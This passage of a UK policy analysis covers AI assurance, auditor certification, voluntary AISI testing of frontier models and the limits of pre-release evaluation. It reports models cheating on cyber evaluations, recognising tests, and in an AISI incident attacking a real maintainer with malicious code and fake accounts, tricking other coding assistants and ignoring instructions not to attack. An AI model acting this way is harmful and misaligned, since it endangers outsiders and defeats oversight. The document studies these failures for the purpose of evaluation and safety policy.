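The government chose to start with professionals because it judged the market too immature for the other two options. Experience in cyber security counted against certifying processes: certification under one international scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. In AI, a method could be obsolete before it was certified, whereas a skilled person can at least change methods when the models change. The government also worried that certifying a method would imply that experts agreed on it when they did not.

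It didn't want to create a regulated profession immediately, so a consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need and map the information they require from clients. Certification or registration would come later, probably starting with auditors.

The government left the certification of AI products out of the plan, saying only that its approach would complement such a scheme if one emerged. So even if the plan succeeds, Britain will have qualified auditors but no official mark to show that a model has passed an audit. In a UK survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already had to be certified before going on sale.

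### What has followed

The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, with an initial term of one year. BCS leads it, and the other founding members include UKAS, BSI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for an event in late September, describes the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs as under way.

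Meanwhile, the routes that the government had ranked second made progress. UKAS finished its pilot of accreditation for AI management systems. According to PECB (2026), UKAS accredited the company on 18 August 2026 to certify people who audit against ISO/IEC 42001. A year earlier, no UKAS-accredited body had offered a certificate in AI assurance skills. But PECB's certificate covers auditing a company's management of AI, not testing a frontier model for hacking skills.

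The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to assess highly capable systems, and said applications would open in spring 2026. In its September programme, techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests the first round was late. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry last updated in July, describes the fund's aims but lists no awards.

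Much of the £11 million fund may already have gone to the new Centre for AI Measurement at NPL. The government put £10.5 million into the centre in January, and Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, calls it "a central pillar" of the fund. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million. If both are right, only £500,000 is left for everyone else. NPL gave no figure in its own announcement. Spending the money on measurement is defensible, because auditors who measure the same thing in different ways can't compare their results, but small assurance firms were expecting an open competition.

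Support for AI verification is newer and vaguer. In October the Cabinet Office promised details of its support "in the coming months". Verification means checking a developer's claims about how it built, tested and assessed a system. One basic problem is proving that the model on sale is the one the auditor examined. The auditor can calculate a short code from the model's file and compare it with the code for the host's file. Altering even one parameter changes the code. Proving that the host uses that file to answer customers is harder and may need special hardware.

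### Fifteen interviews

The best evidence on whether assurance can become a profession comes from Groves and colleagues' interviews with 15 practitioners and experts. The group is small, and many of them have a commercial interest. When asked who should set the standards or certify the professionals, several interviewees proposed their own organisations.

The interviewees agreed that an assessor's job is to test claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, and that the job requires technical, legal and risk management knowledge. Few people have all three, so most interviewees preferred teams of specialists. They disagreed about what the work consists of, and even about what "audit" means.

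Nearly all the interviewees favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but the researchers concluded that it was "not a silver bullet". Skills date quickly, and one interviewee thought that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. Another pointed out that experienced evaluators don't need a certificate, and that if they don't get one, it may come to mark its holder as a beginner. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks that people can add to as their work changes. They mention toxicologists, who recertify every five years, but AI auditors would have to do so much more often.

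The interviewees worried more about standards. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, based on a measure called the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The measure ignores accuracy, so a useless tool that picked applicants by lottery would score close to a perfect 1. Some interviewees still saw the law as a start. Others feared that poor standards would reduce assurance to a formality and discredit the people who perform it. The second group has the better argument where the harm is severe, since a worthless certificate for a dangerous model could make people less careful than they would be without one.

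Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute found limited evidence that current approaches to assurance are effective. The article also reports that many organisations still rely on assessing themselves.

### Six large customers

The British roadmap had not found large customers for auditors, but the White House did in December 2026, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to set up its own safety monitoring team and appoint an outside auditor by the end of the month. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the companies must also have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by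 then.

Oddly, each auditor may start a month before its client has finished writing the standards that the client is supposed to meet. The promises are also voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). British regulators have no right to see the results, although these companies make many of the models that British firms use. Even so, the auditing profession would learn more from six audits of frontier developers than from a skills framework.

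Groves and colleagues report that demand in Britain has lagged behind supply. techUK is more hopeful. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), it describes investors who require evidence of assurance, insurers who take it into account and buyers who are starting to write it into contracts. These pressures are probably real for the London company, which has to win over cautious surgeries, but they are weaker for a frontier developer whose customers need its model more than it needs any one of them.

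Two of the 15 interviewees thought companies had too little reason to buy assurance without regulation and liability. One wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027, announced in advance so that firms had time to prepare. A legal duty would create demand immediately, but a badly written one could leave a few very large firms with most of the market. Another interviewee said this had largely happened under the EU's Digital Services Act, where the auditing requirements were so demanding that the four biggest accountancy firms took most of the work.

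### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with the client. Groves and colleagues call an assessor "third-party" only if it has no contract with the company it assesses, and "second-party" if it does, though they admit that the distinction is less clear in practice. By that definition, much of the market described in the government's "third-party" roadmap is second-party, as are the auditors that the six American companies have agreed to hire.

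Professional training doesn't remove the problem. British accountancy has exams, codes of ethics and a regulator, yet KPMG, which audited the construction company Carillion for 19 years, approved the company's accounts less than a year before it collapsed in January 2018. The regulator later fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion.

The usual reply is to have a regulator choose the auditor and make developers pay a levy, as an approval gate would need to fund its testers. The regulator would pool the levies, pay each accredited firm a fixed fee, and rotate the firms every few years. A second firm would repeat a random sample of the tests, so that a careless or friendly auditor would run a real risk of being caught.

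Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence for independent auditors. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and subject to random rechecks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the safety of a foundation model, and a recheck can only expose a false report if there is a correct result to compare it with.

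Independent auditing of AI could build on existing UK law. The Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to investigate a bank and make the bank pay. Ofcom has a similar power over online services. Auditors of banks must also tell the financial regulators about certain serious problems, whether or not the bank agrees. A similar duty for AI auditors would stop developers from hiding serious audit findings from the regulator.

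But compulsory levies, assigned auditors and a right of access all need an Act of Parliament and a regulator with enough expertise to choose the auditors and recognise bad work. These requirements would remove much of the promised saving in cost and delay. The state would still need far fewer testers of its own, which matters because so few people can do the job. There may also be too few independent firms to rotate. If only four could examine a frontier model properly and two already advised its developer, the regulator would have only two to choose from.

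## The case for voluntary testing and international agreement

Assigned auditors, compulsory levies and approval before release would all need an Act of Parliament, and ministers think that legislating alone could leave Britain worse off. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December 2026 that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Britain might make it one, he said, and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models", as Constantin reports. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that removing the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. The government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until then it relies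 on developers voluntarily letting AISI test their models.

### Why ministers would wait

Reynolds sees much of the AI race as a contest between the United States and China. Britain buys the models but has little say in how fast they improve. He argues that proposing rules when there is nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the developers present and no rules. If a strict British law kept developers away, the new regulator would have nothing to inspect, even though the models would still exist.

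Britain also needs the newest models to defend itself, because attackers would have them even if Britain did not. The Cabinet Office says two government pilots have used frontier AI to help find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in official computer systems.

The economic cost could be large too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The upper figure is worth about £38 billion a year in extra output. If a British rule delayed every gain by two months, output would be lower by a sixth of a year's gain, or roughly £2 billion to £6 billion a year, for as long as the delay lasted. The true loss would be smaller, because firms would keep using older models, but it would still far exceed the cost of testing.

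In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Narayan (2026) argued that openly distributed models make it impossible to be "an isolated island". The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. So if Britain refused a model because it was too good at hacking, a criminal might be able to download a similar one within half a year.

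Officials also fear that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose early access to American models, Constantin reports, citing the Guardian. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister whose government set up AISI, made a similar case in 2025. *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) quotes him as saying that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were already working well with the testers in London.

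Narayan's speech also drew a lesson from the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded, rightly, that expertise matters as much as legislation. But the 1833 Act also gave inspectors a right to enter the mills, while AISI still has to ask developers for access to their models.

Ministers have not ruled out a law. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept the option of introducing protections before international talks finish. Their dispute with the Commons committee is therefore mostly about whether a law or an international agreement should come first.

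### The Manchester Compact

In 2027 Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on the four guardrails set out earlier. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. Burnham has also offered AISI's help to other governments.

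An effective international agreement would also hinder criminals abroad, whereas a British veto might not. If the United States and China required the same safeguard, developers would have to build it into their models everywhere. Developers would also avoid having to pass a different test in every country.

Some AI companies seem to want government intervention. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham told MPs that people in the companies had said it was needed, and suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. This improves the Compact's chances, but it is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's warning, because a company that asks governments to intervene seems less likely to abandon a country for doing so. It may well prefer one international rule to a British one, however.

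The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations don't legally bind members. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration that China signed. The US government has since become more willing to make demands of developers. On 9 October 2026, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

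Another difficulty is that models may improve faster than countries can agree and act. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete has doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued, models would be completing tasks about five times as long by the end of 2027, when G20 leaders might be signing the Compact. Each country would then have to implement it. The Commons committee wants domestic law in the meantime, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety.

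### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit that Britain hosted jointly with South Korea, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit nine months later, saying which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below an intolerable level.

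Most of the largest American developers published a framework on time. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first shortly before the summit, which suggests the deadline had some effect. xAI published only a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Zhipu and the French developer Mistral missed the deadline.

Companies also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but whether they have done so is disputed. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public in March 2025 but published the model's safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. It had called the March version "experimental", so the dispute was partly about whether an experimental model counts as released when anyone can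 use it.

The promise to stop has proved the least secure. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The Seoul text let each company write and revise its own limits, and nobody could penalise a company that changed them. But both companies worried about what their rivals would do, and a rule that applied to all of them would ease that worry. A Manchester Compact would therefore need limits that no company could change alone, and some penalty for crossing them.

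### How AISI tests a model

The government negotiates access to models with developers. It has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which describe how they will work together but create no legal duty to hand over a model. In July 2026, Narayan told MPs that all three were giving AISI their recent core models before release, according to eWeek. The three do not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

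Each agreement also determines whether AISI gets more access than an ordinary customer. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given AISI versions of its models without some safeguards, and access to the reasoning of the program that monitors the models for misuse.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grouped its early tests under four headings: cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. In a cyber test, the model tries to break into a simulated network. According to Constantin, two OpenAI systems recently beat the hardest of these tests in five hours. To test safeguards, AISI's staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse.

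By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models (MLex, 2025). The models had far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology. The time testers needed to defeat the safeguards had risen 40-fold, but the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that every system remained vulnerable to some method.

No law sets how long a test must last, so it usually depends on the launch date. AISI and its American counterpart said they conducted their joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 over a limited period. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Automated tests can fit into a few days. In July 2026, AISI completed 122 runs of one cyber exercise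 in four days. A laboratory trial with novices takes longer, but it may be a better guide to whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

When AISI finds a problem, it tells the developer, who decides whether to delay the launch. OpenAI has said that AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it changed its systems in response. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings also go to national security partners and to institutes abroad.

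The public sees less of what the AI Security Institute (AISI) finds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how abilities and safeguards are changing across many models, which is useful to a minister, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether a particular model is safe to buy. AISI also publishes studies of single questions, and developers summarise some of its findings when they launch a model. AISI has been open about its own mistakes. In the July exercise, models took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had stopped the work, investigated and published the results, and was adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

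AISI's £80 million a year is a little over half of the aviation regulator's 2023 budget, and the nuclear regulator's budget has since passed £100 million. Both regulators also license and inspect, while AISI has just over a hundred technical experts to follow about a dozen developers. If AISI did nothing except test 15 models a year, roughly its pace up to 2025, it would have about £5 million for each. The latest Budget also promised £500 million for purposes that include testing frontier AI and protecting schools and hospitals, though the Prime Minister's Office does not say how much of this AISI will get.

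The more important difference is that airlines and nuclear operators pay most of their regulators' costs through compulsory charges, while taxpayers fund AISI. On this evidence, AISI lacks legal powers more than it lacks money.

### Seventeen days in autumn

The voluntary system failed for a time in September 2026. The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026) reports that the US government asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

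The US government reversed its decision after 17 days. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, following work with the developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer assume it will keep its privileged access.

Britain lost access to the models in September even though it had not passed an AI law, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee access. Ministers could answer that quiet diplomacy restored access in under three weeks, and that a British law might have made Washington less cooperative.

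A legal right to test models would not have solved the problem either. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so a British rule about models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. If the US government forbids an American company to share a model, the company will obey. A British testing law would help most when a developer is free to share a model and wants to sell it in Britain, but would rather not have it tested.

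### What happened in Europe

The European Union has stricter technology laws than Britain, and several AI products have reached it late. These are some of the best-known cases.

| Product | Britain | European Union | Main reason for the EU delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023, with the US | July 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024, with the US | Meta's licence excluded EU users | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly of personal data in training |
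| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | December 2024, two months after the US | Spring 2025 | Competition rules on opening Apple's systems to rivals |
| OpenAI's Sora video maker | February 2025, over two months after the US | February 2025 | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |

Reynolds can fairly cite these delays, and Meta's refusal shows that a developer will sometimes withhold a model from a market of 450 million people. But the stated reasons concerned privacy and competition, not safety tests, and in most cases the product arrived within months.

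Britain kept almost the same data protection law after leaving the EU, yet Meta released its image-reading models there, saying at the time that it faced less uncertainty in Britain. Developers seem to care about how predictable a regulator is as well as how strict the law looks. Britain also waited as long as the EU for Sora, although it had no AI law that could have caused the delay.

The gap that the Centre for the Governance of AI found between the EU and the UK also suggests that regulation has a modest effect. Even if regulation explains the whole gap, it affected about one release in 25. But the EU could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, so these cases don't show how developers will respond to enforcement.

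### What Britain can ask for

Britain has about 69 million people and an economy of roughly £2.9 trillion, which makes it a much smaller market than the EU, though not a negligible one. OpenAI said in 2025 that Britain was among its top three markets for paying subscribers and for developers who build on its models.

Suppose a developer earns £600 million a year from British customers. If a compulsory test cost £5 million and delayed a launch by a month, the developer would lose at most £55 million, and much less if customers kept paying for its older models. Leaving Britain would cost it £600 million a year, so on these invented figures it would stay. But if 30 other countries might copy Britain, each with its own test, the developer could leave to discourage them.

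Individual countries have won changes from AI companies. In March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its Grok model to make sexualised images of real women. X announced new restrictions within days, though other governments were also pressing the company, so the change can't be credited to Britain alone.

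Apple responded differently in February 2025, after the Home Office reportedly issued a secret order for access to data that customers stored with the company. Apple withdrew its strongest form of encryption from British users instead of building a way in. Complying would have damaged a product that Apple markets worldwide as private, whereas Italy had asked OpenAI for fairly cheap changes.

A duty to let AISI test models before release looks more like the Italian request, since three leading developers already allow this. Developers would have to concede much more if the state could refuse a model or see their most closely guarded secrets. Reynolds's warning is therefore more convincing against a broad British veto than against a law making the present tests compulsory, which Labour once planned. The state could start by buying only models that AISI had tested, which would not require threatening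 the rest of the market.

According to Constantin, Byrne thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is true as long as the developer wants to sell here and its own government allows it to.

### Relying on another country's checks

Britain could reduce the burden on developers by accepting assessments that trusted foreign regulators have already done. The MHRA does this for medicines. Since January 2024, companies have been able to ask it to recognise a drug's approval by a regulator in one of seven places, including the United States, the EU and Japan. The company submits the foreign regulator's full assessment. The MHRA aims to decide simple applications within 60 days and harder ones within 110, and it can still refuse approval.

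The EU can evaluate foundation models and restrict them, and American officials preview some of them, but neither issues an approval that Britain could recognise. For now, Britain could rely only on foreign test results.

Suppose American officials have spent six weeks testing a model for hacking and weapons skills. The developer gives AISI the full report and the same version of the model. AISI repeats a few of the most important tests, then spends most of its time on questions the Americans did not ask, such as whether the safeguards hold up against methods British criminals are using. It might finish in two weeks instead of eight. The developer would have less reason to fear 30 separate national tests, and American officials less reason to see AISI as a rival to their own review.

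For this to work, the US would have to share its full results, parts of which may be classified, and tell Britain promptly if it changed its assessment. AISI would need to confirm that the version on sale was the one the US had tested. Most importantly, the two countries would need to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Otherwise, Britain would be accepting an American political judgement as well as the test results.

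A mistake by the first regulator can also spread to every country that relies on it. European authorities largely relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 Max, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Britain closed its airspace to the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the American regulator grounded it. It could do this because it had kept its own experts and its own power to act. Britain also has its own AI experts, but it does not yet have a comparable power to act on AI.

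Chinese open-weight models would need separate treatment because Britain has no arrangement for receiving test results from Beijing. AISI can test these models without permission, as it did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but only after their public release.

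## Do tests before release predict what happens afterwards?

Approval gates, pre-launch safety cases and audits of new models all depend on evidence that testers gather before the public has used the model. Supporters of a gate think this evidence is good enough to justify keeping a foundation model off the market, while supporters of monitoring think the failures that matter mostly appear after release. If the tests predict those failures badly, a gate delays useful models and gives people confidence in dangerous ones.

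The Ada Lovelace Institute raised this doubt in 2024, a year after it had proposed a gate. Its report *Under the radar?* drew on interviews with people who build, test and study foundation models. It concluded that evaluations help people explore what a model can do, but can't by themselves show that the model will be safe in real use. Testers have become much more skilled since then, but they have also found new reasons for doubt.

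### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something, such as break into a simulated network. The score depends heavily on how much help the model gets. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an AI agent appears and how hard a task it can solve. A model that fails a test may therefore succeed for a criminal who gives it more computing power. Scores can also be too high. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats may lack the skill the test was meant to measure.

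Behavioural evaluations test what a model tends to do. A tester might give a coding agent a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, then see whether it breaks the rule or leaves the task unfinished. These tests cover only the situations testers thought to build, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Tests of safeguards measure how much effort it takes to make a model help with something it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* recorded a 40-fold increase in this effort, from minutes of expert time to several hours. That is real progress, but several hours is not much of an obstacle when thousands of people can keep trying for months. The tests also cover only the methods that testers know. The report tracks how test results have changed from one model to the next, but does not compare those results with what each model did after release.

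### Ten thousand clean tests

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare mistakes because it covers a limited number of cases. The GP's software in the earlier example could pass a test on 10,000 consultations and still make dangerous mistakes every day. The same calculation applies to any model.

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, seeing no failures would be surprising, so a tester who sees none can rule out failure rates that high with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

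With 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the model is used 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number might be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. To rule out a rate above one in 100 million, or one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million clean tests.

If a short automated test costs a penny, a frontier developer could easily afford the £3 million needed to run 300 million of them. Finding enough realistic requests for a model that nobody has used yet is harder. Requests from customers of an older model are a good substitute for ordinary questions, but they won't include whatever people try for the first time with the new one. A person or program also has to mark the answers, and if an automatic marker always overlooks one type of mistake, running more tests won't reveal it. Testing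 AI agents on long tasks is far slower and more expensive.

The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. Deliberate misuse breaks that assumption and makes the bound too optimistic. Suppose a fault appears in response to one ordinary request in 10 million. A test of 10,000 requests would miss it 99.9% of the time, and ordinary users would encounter it about ten times a day. But an attacker who searches for that request and finds it can reuse it and share it, so the failure rate for anyone who uses it deliberately may be close to 100%. No number of ordinary test requests can rule this out. Testers have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would, and the result then depends on how well they search.

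### AISI's incident

The most detailed evidence on how far tests reveal a model's behaviour comes from a test that went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise in which agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems on 28 July 2026, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

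The exercise required models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs by the company's model Mythos 5. The worst was the attempt, described earlier, to get a real software project to accept the model's code. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the code was malicious and the fake accounts were meant to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The model also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping.

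Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June, so it had already judged the model fit for use before AISI saw this behaviour. A model can therefore have a dangerous tendency that nobody acts on before release. Anthropic's customers may not have been at risk of the same attack, because the test was more permissive than ordinary use.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers investigated whether this was an honest mistake. A model working on a long task regularly summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced its misleading wording with neutral language, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real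 person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of the 25 runs. When the researchers separately asked it about the situation, about four additions were enough for it to usually answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

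This is a problem for any pre-release test that relies on asking a model questions. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about an action and take the action anyway. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, all made by Anthropic.

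Järviniemi and colleagues next built 100 simulated cyber challenges, each with a clear target, and recorded how often eight models targeted someone else instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Simulated runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
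| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

A regulator could easily overinterpret the two zeros. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.6% after 500 clean runs and 1% after 300. These bounds are too tight because the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios and so aren't fully independent. If repeating a scenario added no information, the bound for both models would be 3%.

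The zeros may also have different causes. When the models stopped short of an attack, GPT-5.5's written reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly described the attack as harmful or outside its task. A model that stops because it can't get an email account may go ahead once someone gives it one, so a regulator would need to see the reasoning as well as the score.

Test results also depend on the set-up. In AISI's original exercise, Mythos 5 did something unsanctioned in about a fifth of its runs. In the simulations, it reached the much more serious stage of attempted delivery in 60% of runs. The simulated runs began with an account of earlier failed attempts, which may have pushed the model towards extreme methods. An approval rule with a 5% limit would mean very little unless it also fixed the test conditions.

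### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5 in the simulations, possibly because of the company's work on alignment (making models reliably act as intended). But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

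In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if the targets had seemed real, but the researchers point out that its attacks broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real.

Some clues that a model is being tested are hard to remove. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put an agent in a closed test environment and found that, despite countermeasures, it could identify the institute by name and work out who was operating it. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI has reported signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

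A failed test is usually better evidence than a passed one. A model that attacks an outsider in a simulation has shown that it can choose to do so, but a model that behaves well may be good, unable to do harm, or aware that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated. A regulator that approves models before release could therefore treat serious failures as grounds for refusal, but it would need other evidence before approving a model that passed.

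### METR's review of Anthropic

Developers could also provide evidence from their knowledge of how they trained and used a model. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic tries to combine this knowledge with test results. It argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the faults it knows about are likely to cause little harm. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

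METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less weight to the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

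Limited ability is a sound reason for calling a model safe, but that reason stops applying as models become more capable. If METR is right, the present methods work best for less capable models, which need them least.

The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what METR published, although it made no redactions. In November METR reported on a second section, this time with much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Two expert organisations with much of the same evidence could not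 settle whether Anthropic's models had reached this threshold, which suggests that thresholds in a law or a company policy can be less objective than they look.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising for managing misalignment risk than assessing one model when it goes on sale. A company's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public does, and the controls around it can change in that time. This favours a continuing duty to show safety over a single decision at launch, at least for this type of risk.

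### The tested model and the model in use

A test result is useful to the GP's surgery only if it applies to the model the surgery is using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether an outsider could establish this. It covered seven cloud hosts and nine developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

One author scored each developer on 29 questions, such as whether it gives every version a fixed name, announces changes in behaviour and links its safety results to a particular version. The maximum score was 37. The author used more than 270 pieces of evidence from public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Scores for the previous year were based on archived web pages.

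The average score was 16.4, or about 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its figures for dangerous abilities combined results from several internal versions.

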